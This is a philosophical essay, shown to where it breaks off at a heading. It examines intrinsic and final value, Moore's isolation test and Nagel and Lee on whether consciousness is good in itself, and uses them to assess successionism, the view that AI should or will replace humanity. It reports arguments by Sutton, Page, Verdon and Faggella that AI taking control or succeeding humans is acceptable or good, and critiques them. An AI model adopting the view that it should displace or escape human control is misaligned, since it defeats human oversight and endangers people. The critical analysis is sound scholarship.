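# Whether Consciousness and Intelligence Are Valuable in Themselves, and What Successionism Assumes About Value

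## What it means for something to have value in itself

A thing has value in itself, or final value, when it is good for its own sake and not only for what it brings about. Plato and Aristotle disputed which things are good in this way, and later philosophers have proposed many candidates, including pleasure, knowledge, virtue, love, beauty and consciousness. The dispute now matters to an argument about the far future, because successionists hold that artificial minds could take over from humanity, whether or not humans continue to exist, and that this could be acceptable or even good.

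Suppose that no human beings are left and that brilliant machines fill the galaxy, proving theorems, rearranging stars and building better machines. Whether anything of value remains depends partly on facts about the machines, such as whether they feel anything. But two people could agree on all those facts and still disagree about whether anything of value remains. One might hold that theorems and engineering on that scale are worth having even if nobody experiences them, and the other that a galaxy without experience is worth no more than lifeless rock. Further study of the machines would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the ground of value, the feature that makes a life or a world valuable.

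### Final, intrinsic and instrumental value

The usual way to arrive at the idea of final value is to keep asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses the example of helping someone in need. Helping is good because it meets the person's needs. Meeting those needs is good, perhaps, because it brings pleasure. If someone then asks why pleasure is good, the only answer left may be that it just is. Whatever comes at the end of such a chain has final value. The earlier steps have instrumental value, which is the value of a means. They add no value of their own, so the world would lose none if people reached the same pleasure by a shorter route.

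The philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued that all value is derivative, because nobody could ever know that a thing had non-derivative, or final, value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a thing might have final value whether or not anyone could know it. That is a fair reply to Beardsley's conclusion, but value that nobody could detect would be little help to someone deciding the future of a galaxy.

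Intrinsic value, in the strict sense, is value that a thing has because of its internal properties alone. Final value is value that a thing has for its own sake. The two may well coincide in a pleasure, since what makes it good is how it feels. But a dead friend's ring can have final value that is not intrinsic. The person who keeps it may treasure it for its own sake, and would not trade it for a better reminder of the friend. Yet the ring has this value because it belonged to the friend, which is a fact about its history rather than its internal properties, so an exact copy would lack it.

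Christine Korsgaard distinguished final value from intrinsic value in 1983. She argued that final value contrasts with instrumental value, whereas intrinsic value contrasts with extrinsic value, the value a thing has through its relations to other things. Her example was a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people value for its own sake because of the part it plays in their lives. Beardsley had raised the same possibility about a rare stamp, and Shelly Kagan later gave the example of the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation.

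Not everyone accepts that objects like these have final value. On W. D. Ross's view, only facts are good in themselves, so the ring itself is not good in this way, but the fact that it was the friend's and that someone who loved him still has it is. The friendship is part of that fact, so the fact's value depends on its internal features. Opponents reply that the ring may have final value as well. Both sides can accept that history affects what has value. If it does, two galaxies could be alike in every present detail and still differ in value because one grew out of human civilisation and the other did not.

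### Good, and good for someone

Philosophers also distinguish what is good simpliciter, or good without qualification, from what is good for a particular being. If John is a villain, his robust health is good for him, but it doesn't follow that his being healthy is good simpliciter, and someone might well think it bad. Whether the galaxy is a better place because the machines are in it is therefore a separate question from whether any of them is better off for being as it is. In *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, Lee (2018) calls these two kinds of value "global" and "individual".

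Some philosophers deny that anything is good without qualification. Peter Geach pointed out that "x is a yellow bird" splits into "x is a bird" and "x is yellow", while "x is a good singer" does not split into "x is a singer" and "x is good". He concluded that things are good only as members of a kind, such as singers or knives. Judith Thomson made the looser claim that whatever is good is good in some way. If they are right, "it is good that machines fill the galaxy" is incomplete until the speaker adds for whom or in what respect it is good.

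Michael Zimmerman replies that Geach's tests fail to show a real difference between "good" and "yellow", and that being good for its own sake is a specifically moral way of being good. Poppy Mankowitz used linguistic evidence to argue in 2024 that English has a moral sense of "good" that is not relative to any kind, standard or end. These replies seem enough to show that the successionist's sentence makes sense, but we can't tell from grammar whether it is ever true.

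A welfare subject is a being for whom things can go better or worse. A moral patient is a being that matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. On many views the same beings are both, but the ideas are distinct. A gardener can talk about what is good for a rose without supposing that cutting the rose wrongs it. Immanuel Kant held that every rational being has a dignity "above all price", however well or badly its life is going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if this dignity were an infinite quantity of final value, our world would be the best possible one simply because it contains rational beings. Kant rejected that conclusion, so his claim makes better sense as one about how to treat rational beings. Read that way, it gives no reason to create more of them. A person could therefore accept that the machines would be moral patients without accepting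 that a galaxy full of them is better than an empty one.

### Consciousness, sentience and intelligence

The phrase "brilliant machines" leaves open whether the machines are conscious or sentient. A creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, as there is something it is like to see red or taste soup. Lee uses "valence" for how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and sentience is the capacity for experiences that have valence. Intelligence is the capacity to reach goals across many environments, a definition that doesn't mention experience.

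A chess program finds moves that no grandmaster would find, but hardly anyone thinks there is anything it is like to be the program. It is competent only at chess, so by the definition it has at most a little intelligence. But we can imagine a program that is also competent at medicine, mathematics and war, and the definition still would not require it to feel anything. A newborn can reach almost no goals without help, yet on the ordinary view hunger distresses it and warmth soothes it. We can also imagine an emotionless experiencer, a creature that sees blue and hears a low hum but never finds any sight, sound or thought even slightly pleasant or unpleasant. There is something it is like to be this creature, so it is conscious, but it is not sentient.

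We can separate these traits in thought, but some of them may be inseparable in reality. Perhaps nothing could be generally competent without feeling something. Lee answers this worry with the example of lobsters. People can work out what they should conclude if lobsters are conscious and if they are not, even though one of the two suppositions may be impossible in the strictest sense. The possibilities that matter are those that could be true for all anyone knows, and these include machines in the galaxy that resemble the chess program, the emotionless experiencer, or a very clever newborn.

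### Moore's isolation test

The definitions leave open which things have value in themselves. In the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a thought experiment for finding out. We imagine a thing existing "in absolute isolation", with nothing else in the universe, and ask whether its existence would still be good. To rank two things, we imagine each alone in its own universe and compare the two universes.

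Moore thought that this procedure guards against two errors. First, people easily mistake what they cannot do without for something good in itself. He thought freedom, for example, might be necessary for anything very good to exist in this world, but worthless on its own. Second, people may assume that the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. Moore rejected this assumption in his "principle of organic unities". Let *a* be the value of admiring something beautiful, considered apart from whether the thing exists, and *b* the value of the beautiful thing's existence. When the beautiful thing exists and causes the admiration, the whole has a further value *c*, and the total is *a* + *b* + *c*. Moore took *a* to be moderate, *b* to be tiny or zero, and *c* to be large.

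Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, argued that a world without pleasure would have no value, and hence that pleasure is the only thing with final value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains that Moore could accept the premise but reject the conclusion, because pleasure might be necessary for any value, and love or knowledge might still make the whole much better once pleasure is present. The same objection applies to arguments about machines. Even if a galaxy without experience would be worthless, it doesn't follow that experience is what makes other galaxies good, or that more of it is always better.

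Moore (1922) later gave the definition behind the test in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*. He called a kind of value intrinsic if whether a thing has it, and how much, depends solely on the thing's own nature. A thing therefore has the same intrinsic value in all circumstances, and anything exactly like it has the same amount, because two things can be distinct without differing in nature.

Moore distinguished intrinsic value from objective value. If "better" meant "favoured by evolution", it would be an objective fact that one type of creature is better than another. But under different conditions or laws of nature, evolution would favour the other type, so the first would not be better in itself. By the same reasoning, if machines displaced humanity, that would show only that they were fitter for the conditions in which they did so.

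### The beautiful world that nobody sees

Moore's best-known use of this way of thinking was against another of Sidgwick's claims, that no one would consider it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings. In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of the *Principia*, Moore (1903) replied that he did consider it rational. He asked his readers to imagine two worlds in which no human being ever has lived or ever could live. One is as beautiful as they can make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in such proportion that nothing jars. The other is the ugliest they can conceive, a single heap of filth. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one. He also thought that if people could achieve nothing better than beauty, they would have a duty to make the world more beautiful.

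Moore granted that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it, and that in any real choice the effects on conscious beings would come first. But if the unseen beautiful world is even slightly better than the heap of filth, then something outside human existence has value in itself and Sidgwick's principle is false. By the same reasoning, a galaxy of unfeeling machines could have some value if what they built was beautiful.

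Later in the book, in *The Ideal*, Moore called the value of unseen beauty negligible beside the value of being conscious of beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his verdict that a beautiful world is better than an ugly one even if nobody ever sees either was among the most contested claims in the book, and he implicitly gave it up in his *Ethics* of 1912, where he held that everything good in itself involves some state of consciousness. Moore therefore ended up agreeing with Sidgwick on this question, which suggests that his original intuition was not very firm. He had offered no argument for it beyond the hope that some readers would agree. Nobody has practice judging universes that contain only one item, and there is no independent way to check the answers.

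The philosopher T. L. S. Sprigge, who was sympathetic to hedonism (the view that pleasure alone has positive value in itself), makes a more specific objection in *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?*. He suggests that when Moore believed he was conceiving a world without minds, he was really conceiving that world as it would appear to someone enjoying it. His evidence is that when he tries to imagine the same world, he finds that the supposedly unobserved things have an attraction that, in his view, only a pleasurable experience can have.

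The argument that nobody can conceive of unseen beauty is weak. We can picture a valley from some angle without picturing a person standing there, and geologists easily suppose that rivers existed before anything could see them. But a more modest version of the argument is a serious objection. People who picture the valley enjoy picturing it, and they can't reliably tell how much of their verdict comes from that enjoyment.

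Roderick Chisholm's later version of the test explicitly includes a judge. It asks what attitude it would be fitting to have towards a state of affairs when one contemplates it purely as such, leaving aside its circumstances and consequences. Krister Bykvist raised a difficulty for this version with the case of happy egrets in a world where nobody exists to welcome their happiness. If welcoming something requires that it be real, nobody could welcome that state of affairs, and it is odd to call an impossible attitude fitting. Defenders can appeal instead to attitudes that do not require their object to be real. Preference is presumably one, and comparing two futures requires no other attitude.

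The ring example shows a different limit of the isolation test. A ring alone in the universe never belonged to anyone, so isolating it removes what made it precious. The test can therefore detect only intrinsic value in the strict sense. A. C. Ewing thought a better theory of value would let some relations count. Anyone who cares whether future minds descend from human beings will have to agree with him or follow Ross and count the history as part of what is good.

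The test works better when the two worlds differ in few respects. Moore's own example in *The Ideal* is a person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, none of which exists. He judged a universe containing only this person greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and company are real, partly because the person's beliefs are false. Both universes include an observer by design, so readers do not add one by accident when imagining them. But the second universe also contains more people, which could affect the comparison. Moore saw this and varied the case so that the scenery and company do exist, but the person only imagines them and does not believe in them. He thought that inferior too. Readers who reject his verdicts will still know which feature they disagree about. A hedonist must say that machines enjoying private illusions forever would lack nothing,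 as long as the illusions were pleasant enough.

### Three questions about the machine galaxy

If anything in the galaxy is valuable in itself, it might be experience of any kind, only pleasant experience, intelligence, or a whole that requires more than any one of these.

A value is agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aim, and agent-relative if stating it fully requires referring to the person who holds it, as in "my children". If some values are agent-relative, human beings could have good reason to resist a future that an impartial stranger would welcome.

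By Moore's definition, a perfect duplicate has all the intrinsic value of the original, so swapping one for the other would leave the total intrinsic value unchanged. But a person who keeps a dead friend's ring would lose something if it were swapped for a duplicate, and human beings may be irreplaceable in the same way.

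## What successionists say is valuable

The AI researcher Andrew Critch apparently coined the word "successionism", but several people had already defended the idea of artificial minds taking over from humanity. They disagree about what would make such a future good, and some of their arguments are forecasts with no value judgment.

The modest form of successionism claims that some kind of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable. The bold form claims that the kind we are likely to get, if nobody prevents it, would be good. Someone could accept the modest claim and still want to stop all of today's AI companies. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit accuses successionists of switching between the two claims.

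### Losing control and ceasing to exist

In 2026 a series of blog posts critical of successionism divided it into two views. One, control successionism, holds that human decisions and judgments should not steer the future. Its mild form is a proposal about government. People can currently build institutions only out of other people, but AI systems might make better ones possible if they turned out to be provably incorruptible. The critic thought this reasonable. The strong form holds that humans should not choose or judge even in their own lives, and that AI systems should direct everything of their own volition.

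Experiential successionists think that a universe in which only AIs had experiences could have moral value, and could be better than one with humans in it. The critic thinks the universe has moral value because humans, and probably animals, have good or bad experiences.

Either kind of succession could happen without the other. A machine government might look after ten billion contented people forever. Or people might keep making every decision themselves but choose, family by family, to raise artificial heirs instead of children until no humans remained. Neither label fits someone who would welcome a galaxy full of brilliant machines that feel nothing, because nobody's experience would make that world valuable.

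Transhumanists want to use technology to change human beings, for example by extending life, enhancing intelligence or uploading minds to computers. Émile Torres argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the term "successionism" obscures how much the movement has in common with transhumanism. Many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still want "posthumans" to replace our biological species, as long as the posthumans are transformed human beings. Torres is right that the species could disappear either way. But if uploading preserves a person, people who uploaded themselves would survive, whereas successionists do not require anyone to survive.

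Other people would like humanity to end without successors, perhaps because they think human lives contain too much suffering or that humans do too much harm to other animals. They could see an Earth without people or machines as an improvement. Most successionists would see it as a disaster, and might well prefer an Earth with present-day humanity.

Someone can also expect AI to take control without being a successionist. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man at a large AI company who expected superintelligent AI to rule over humanity permanently. He told her that he didn't prefer this outcome, though he thought it much better than everyone dying. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* treats it as understandable for people who think humanity is certain to end to take comfort in the survival of other minds, but objects to choosing that end and being happy about it. The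 newer word "handoverism" covers both the forecast and the endorsement, since Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, defines it as the idea that humanity will, or should, hand control of its future to AI.

### Descent

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave one of the earliest defences of succession. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, he said the end of biological humanity alarmed him less than it did many people because he considered intelligent machines our progeny, "built in our image and likeness, ourselves in more potent form". He called them our "mind children" and said we should give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute.

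Moravec valued descent, among other things. If aliens built machines exactly like ours, those machines would have just as much intrinsic value by Moore's definition, but they would not be our progeny, so Moravec's reason for being calm would not apply to them. Descent matters here in the same way that a ring's history matters to someone who keeps it because it belonged to a dead friend.

Descent from us can't be enough by itself, though. A chess program also comes from human minds, and nobody would want humanity to give way to it. Moravec also describes our successors as like us and powerful. A machine like us in every important way would presumably be conscious, but a machine could also inherit our ingenuity and ambition without our capacity to feel. It is unclear whether the phrase "mind children" covers such a machine.

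In *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026), Sigal Samuel describes meeting a researcher from a major AI company at a symposium in New York in September 2025. He had a less demanding idea of descent. He thought it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems are trained on human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. But a library on an empty planet would also preserve the text, so he would need to explain what the machines add. That might be consciousness or intelligence, in which case descent would explain little of the value he sees in the outcome.

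The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), takes a different view of kinship. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that we could celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified that they are not us, and that "it's our choice". He admitted to finding it odd that people could choose something they feel so strongly about. If it is a choice, someone who declines to see AIs as offspring is making no mistake, so kinship cannot be what makes succession good.

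Patel objected that kinship would not be reassuring even if it were real. Nazis were human, yet anyone would be alarmed to hand power to the next generation if they learned it would be Nazi. Kulveit objected that most people want their own children to inherit the future. Humanity already has biological descendants, so anyone who argues from descent has to explain why mechanical ones should come first.

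### Equal standing

According to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for disagreeing with him that we should let digital minds take over. We know of the argument only from other people's reports, so any account of Page's reasoning is partly a reconstruction.

Speciesism means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species alone, and the word is usually meant as a comparison with racism. Page seems to think that if a digital mind has whatever makes a human being matter, it should not count for less merely because it is made of silicon. This is a claim about value, but it does not specify what makes a human being matter. If the answer is consciousness and the machines have none, then preferring humans is not speciesist. Whether Page needs the successor to be conscious therefore depends on an account of moral standing that the reports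 do not include.

Equal standing also doesn't imply that digital minds should take over. A country can treat immigrants as equals without making its existing citizens leave. To justify replacement, Page would need a further claim, for example that digital minds would live better lives than ours or do more good with the same resources. We also can't tell from the charge of speciesism whether he would have welcomed human extinction or merely tolerated it.

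Sutton appealed to equal standing in a 2023 talk at a conference of the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He wanted people to consider treating some AIs, though not self-driving vehicles, more like citizens than tools. He argued that people with different goals mostly manage to live together, and that humans and AIs might too. But he also warned that AIs held in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as our "successors", and urged people not to resist their rise. His argument about slavery supports treating AIs as citizens who live alongside us, but not letting them take over from us as successors.

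Musk has since written something that sounds closer to Page's side. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that Musk posted in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us. The comparison does treat humans as a means to something else, but computers don't normally erase the bootloader after it runs, so the post is compatible with humans surviving.

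### Intelligence and inevitability

In later statements Sutton has relied more on prediction. He gave Patel a four-step argument. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run. Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, over time the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power. He concluded that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) lists the same four points in its account of his September 2025 remarks.

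None of these steps is a claim about value. Intelligence matters in them only because it brings power, and someone could accept all four steps and dread the outcome. The steps also don't imply extinction. At the Toronto conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that history contains almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. He also told Patel that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the forecast, because if succession will happen whatever anyone decides, it will happen to people who would have refused it.

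Sutton adds claims about value to the argument. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he thinks that understanding intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. He also asked Patel to step back from being human and take the point of view of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, as parents make intelligent children without understanding intelligence. Now people are designing minds. Designers would understand these minds, so they could change them in new ways and at different speeds, and the minds could then design others. Sutton counts this as one of the four great stages of the universe and thinks we should be proud of our part in it.

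Sutton is blunter in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, where he wrote that if we see AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Even if AI is inevitable, we would need a separate argument to show that we should welcome it. When Patel suggested giving AI prosocial values, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that we can all agree on. If there are none, it is unclear why Sutton, judging from the universe's point of view, should favour designed minds over dust.

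Sutton says that experience is the foundation of all intelligence. He uses "experience" in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning the stream of observations, actions and rewards from which a system learns. A system could learn from such a stream without being conscious, so neither his forecast nor his pride in designed minds depends on those minds being conscious.

### A tendency of the physical universe

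Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that appeared in 2022 and wants people to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, is a physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos. Like Sutton, Verdon appeals to the direction the universe is going, but he tries to derive that direction from physics.

In the notes on e/acc's principles that Kulveit quotes, Verdon begins with dissipative adaptation, an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. Matter that is out of equilibrium can rearrange itself into forms that extract energy from their surroundings and use it to preserve and copy themselves. On this account, life arose this way. Verdon infers that futures are exponentially more probable if matter in them has adapted to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and convert it into more entropy (roughly, disorder). One goal of e/acc is to acknowledge this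 process and help accelerate it.

The first part of this is a claim about how matter behaves, which physicists can dispute. The goal of accelerating the process rests on a claim about value, even though most of e/acc's argument is about probability. Someone could accept everything Verdon says about energy and still prefer the process to go more slowly, just as an oncologist who understands exactly why a tumour grows has no reason to help it grow. The value claim is plainer in Verdon's other descriptions of e/acc, which according to Vox he calls a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems.

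The physical principle doesn't require the successor to be conscious. Unfeeling machines that captured enough energy would satisfy it as well as conscious ones, and so would some processes that involve no intelligence. Verdon has also written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He does not make human extinction a goal there, but the principle would give nobody a reason to prevent it if machines were better at capturing energy. *Unpicking Extinction* describes a noisy argument on X about e/acc's "apparent complacency" towards extinction, and the phrase seems to describe this attitude fairly.

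### The flame of consciousness

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has made the most explicit claim about value. He argues that people should create a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond human beings that we would want it to replace us. He organised the New York symposium and hosts a series of interviews on the subject, including *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, with Sutton.

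Samuel reports that Faggella asked the audience at his talk to suppose that consciousness is a flame, and perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humanity is the torch that carries it now, but may not be the best one. If AI could carry the flame much further, and produce bliss and other kinds of value we could never dream of, shouldn't we let it? This argument requires the successor to be conscious, because a machine that felt nothing would not preserve consciousness, however intelligent it was.

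Faggella's metaphor assumes some of what he needs to show. A flame can pass from one torch to another and lose nothing, so anyone who accepts the comparison has already accepted that the carriers are replaceable. The comparison also partly works against him, because lighting a second torch does not put out the first. Other things being equal, a universe with both human and artificial minds would contain more of the flame than one with artificial minds alone. Faggella would have to add that humans use resources that better minds could do more with, or that humans would stand in the way. The philosopher Derek Shiller has given a more careful argument of this kind, based on welfare.

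Faggella also says that the future should contain more "potentia", his term for something like the whole range of powers that living things have or could develop. Others have found the word hard to define. David Shapiro (2026) says in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that, as far as he can tell, it means "the spark of life". Critics suspect that using it only postpones the objections to more familiar candidates, such as complexity. A machine could have enormous powers and no experience. It would presumably have a great deal of potentia but no flame, and Faggella would have to decide which of the two he cares about.

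He goes further than tolerating human extinction. At the symposium he said it would be silly to try to preserve the species as it is, and asked whether we should tie our moral aspirations forever to 23 chromosomes. Elsewhere he has written that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. But he welcomes replacement only by a worthy successor. Some sympathetic readers think his main question is what sort of process should shape the future, and that he leaves open whether AIs will replace us.

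### How far the view has spread

Samuel concludes that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. She bases this partly on who attended the symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, including people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. Faggella's talk received loud applause, and a couple of dozen people met afterwards to discuss the end of humanity.

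This is good evidence that some people who work on AI sincerely hold the view, since at least one of them explained it cheerfully to a journalist, but it is much weaker evidence of how many do. The event was by invitation only, and Samuel could attend only if she named nobody but the keynote speakers, so readers can't check who said what. Some who attended also disagreed with the view, including Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who came to say that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". If Faggella was right, successionists are rare everywhere else. Some of the guests on the balcony were transhumanists rather than successionists. One biologist wanted humans to merge with AI, and expected only a select group to make it through the change.

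Samuel also mentions well-known supporters of e/acc, but wanting to build AI quickly is different from being willing to let it replace us. The investor Marc Andreessen listed some of e/acc's thinkers among his "patron saints", but he also wrote in his manifesto, in a passage that Kulveit quotes, that we will always be the masters of technology, which is nearly the opposite of control successionism. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, boasted about speed when he told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me". To find out how common successionism is, someone would have to survey AI researchers with separate questions about speed, loss of control and extinction.

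### Why people find it attractive

Kulveit spends most of his essay on why successionism might spread rather than whether it is true. He argues that it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Most people who build advanced AI have heard the argument that humans would struggle to control minds far more powerful than their own, yet they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. Kulveit also lists other sources of discomfort, including sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, and the conflict between these fears and a lifelong habit of expecting technology to improve things.

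People constantly recombine ideas they have picked up, and Kulveit expects the combinations that ease the discomfort to catch on. Successionism eases it very well because it lets builders see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and believe that the future will be good. It can also draw on beliefs that many people already hold for other reasons, such as the conviction, learned from campaigns against racism, that we should keep widening the circle of beings who matter. Kulveit doesn't think that everyone in AI will become a successionist. Others tell themselves that the risk is small, or that it is better for the good guys to build the technology first.

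Even if all this is correct, the origin of a belief does not show that it is false. A patient may believe that a lump is harmless because the alternative is too frightening, and the lump may still be harmless. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called it bad form to psychologise one's opponents before answering their arguments, and thought that someone could write a similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. Another reader wondered whether a very high estimate of the chance of doom might also be comforting, since further bad news would then hurt less. A defender of succession pointed out that he did not work in AI, so he had nothing of that kind to feel uneasy about.

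Kulveit answered that moral philosophy is so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that those without much philosophical training tend to adopt the reasons that suit what they already believe. He also said that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he had in mind. His argument seems a good reason not to be impressed that some AI researchers accept the view, since they would probably find it attractive whether or not it was true. It is less convincing as an account of where the view came from, because Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when hardly anyone building AI had reason to feel guilty about it.

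In an appendix, Kulveit gives reasons for thinking successionism false. One is that humans could become much wiser, individually or together, and should improve themselves before they consider handing over to anything else. Another is that we understand consciousness and value so poorly that replacing humanity might irreversibly destroy things whose value we have not yet recognised. Unlike the explanation from dissonance, these arguments give even successionists who feel no guilt a reason to wait.

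## Whether consciousness is valuable in itself

Faggella's comparison of consciousness to a flame suggests that more of it, burning for longer, would be better. That follows only if the claim that consciousness matters means that experience is good as such, so that even a faint experience nobody enjoys adds something to the world. The claim may instead mean that certain experiences, such as joy, are good, while others are neutral or bad. Or it may mean that consciousness makes a creature a welfare subject, a being whose life can go well or badly, without making that life go any better. A sceptic may grant that consciousness has some importance but deny that a being needs it to matter.

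These claims agree about happy human beings, so philosophers use stranger cases to separate them.

### Experience as such

Thomas Nagel made the best-known remark in favour of valuing experience in itself in his essay "Death" (1970). He said that some elements of experience make life better and others make it worse, but that what remains when we set both aside is "emphatically positive". He concluded that life is worth living even when the bad elements are plentiful and the good ones are too few to outweigh them, because experience itself makes up the difference.

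Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of bare experience is worth +3 and that the painfulness of a mild toothache is worth −2 an hour. An hour in which a creature feels only the toothache is then worth +1. On this view, the experience of pain is good on balance, and the creature is better off aching than feeling nothing.

Suppose ten people have rich lives, and each hour of each life is worth +100, of which 3 comes from bare experience and 97 from love, music, understanding and so on. Together, their lives are worth 1,000 an hour. At 3 an hour each, 334 creatures that see a slight brightness, and feel nothing about it, are worth 1,002. On these figures, anyone who could create only one of the two groups should create the 334 creatures. Nagel did not say that value adds up across lives in this way, and someone could accept his remark without accepting that claim. But a person who wants consciousness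 to spread as widely as possible seems to assume that value does add up across lives.

In his 2018 paper, Lee defends the neutral view, on which consciousness is neither good nor bad in itself. He compares two worlds, each with one creature. One creature experiences only slight brightness, and the other spends its whole existence in dreamless sleep. Lee finds it hard to see why the world with the brightness is better. He warns that people who prefer it may be reacting as they would to a choice between a lit universe and a dark one. Many would prefer the lit universe, but few would say that light is good in itself. He also suggests replacing the brightness with a low rumble or a salty taste, in case people's judgments depend on brightness in particular.

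Lee then uses pain to test how valuable bare experience could be. Few people would say that a patient is better off awake during a root canal. A defender of Nagel may reply that an hour of unconsciousness is different from a whole existence without experience. But it is even harder to see what being awake would add for someone whose entire life consisted of dental surgery.

Lee's argument from symmetry seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on a judgement about one unusual creature. He imagines a philosopher in Hell, where every life is unbroken pain, fear and failure. She might well decide that consciousness is bad in itself and that zombies, which have no experience, are lucky. We would think she was generalising from an unrepresentative sample, but people in more comfortable places who find consciousness precious may be making the same mistake. Consciousness differs from knowledge in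 this respect, because agony is as typical a case of consciousness as delight, while it is hard to think of any knowledge that is bad in itself.

Defenders of the positive view, on which consciousness is good in itself, can compare consciousness to achievement. Some philosophers think that even a bad achievement, such as successfully murdering a cat, has a little value as an achievement. Perhaps even a bad experience, such as agony, has a little value as an experience. But anyone who doubts this about agony will probably doubt it about the murder too.

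Defenders can also give bare experience only a trace of value, so that the faintest pain outweighs it and the toothache is bad after all. Lee finds this more plausible than Nagel's version but objects that it makes the value of consciousness negligible. The value is negligible in a single creature, but it can add up across a galaxy. At +0.003 an hour for bare experience, the ten people would together be worth 970.03 an hour, and 323,344 of the dim creatures, far fewer than a galaxy has room for, would outweigh them.

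The version Lee likes best makes the value grow with how conscious a creature is, so that a fly's experience is worth little and a human's much more. This requires a measure of consciousness, and there is no agreed one. Lee suggests counting the simplest experiences that make up a larger one, or the number of ways in which an experience can vary. Even with a measure, defenders would have to decide whether some pain is so bad that unconsciousness would be better, however conscious the creature. If no pain is that bad, terrible suffering can be good on balance in a conscious enough mind. If some pain is, there is a limit to what consciousness can be worth, and making minds ever more conscious eventually adds almost no value.

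None of this refutes Nagel. Lee reports that some readers find the neutral view obvious while others find the positive view more intuitive, and he thinks further argument may not settle the disagreement. But people who hold the positive view have to accept some very surprising trades, and they have little support for it besides that intuition.

### The genus and its species

Some of the disagreement may be about words. Uriah Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness*, distinguishes the generic question of what value consciousness has as such from the specific question of what value some kinds of consciousness have. He compares them to two ways of asking whether animals are valuable. Suppose that fish and birds are valuable but reptiles, amphibians and mammals are not. Then animals are valuable in the sense that some animals are, but not in the sense that being an animal makes something valuable.

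Kriegel uses the distinction to answer Lee. On Kriegel's reading, Lee thinks that only pleasant and painful experiences have value in themselves, and concludes that consciousness does not. But someone could accept the same facts and say that consciousness is valuable because some kinds of it are. Both would be right, because one is answering the generic question and the other is answering the specific question.

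This diagnosis is fair, but the case for spreading consciousness across a galaxy depends on the generic question. If only fish and birds were valuable, nobody would have a reason to fill a continent with frogs. Kriegel himself proposes to read "consciousness is valuable" as the claim that every conscious state has value because it is conscious, which Lee denies. Lee also objects to a looser reading on which a few good instances are enough. On that reading, existence would be valuable in itself, since some ways of existing are pleasant, and consciousness would also be bad in itself, since some experiences are agony.

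Kriegel also argues for a positive answer to the generic question. A zombie, in philosophy, is a physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. Suppose you must choose between two futures. In one, a medical procedure turns you into something like a zombie overnight, but your thinking and motivation work as before. In the other, you stay conscious but have considerably more pain and frustration than pleasure and satisfaction. Kriegel thinks most of us would easily choose the unpleasant future, as long as the pain was not overwhelming. He takes this to suggest that we value being conscious as such.

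The choice does not isolate bare experience, though, because a person with an unpleasant life still remembers her past, talks to her friends and finds some things interesting. Lee mentions features like these to explain why it might be better for a terminally ill patient in permanent pain to stay conscious. If we take all these features away, the choice is between becoming a zombie and feeling one dull ache forever, and it is much less clear that anyone should prefer the ache.

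### Which experiences are good or bad

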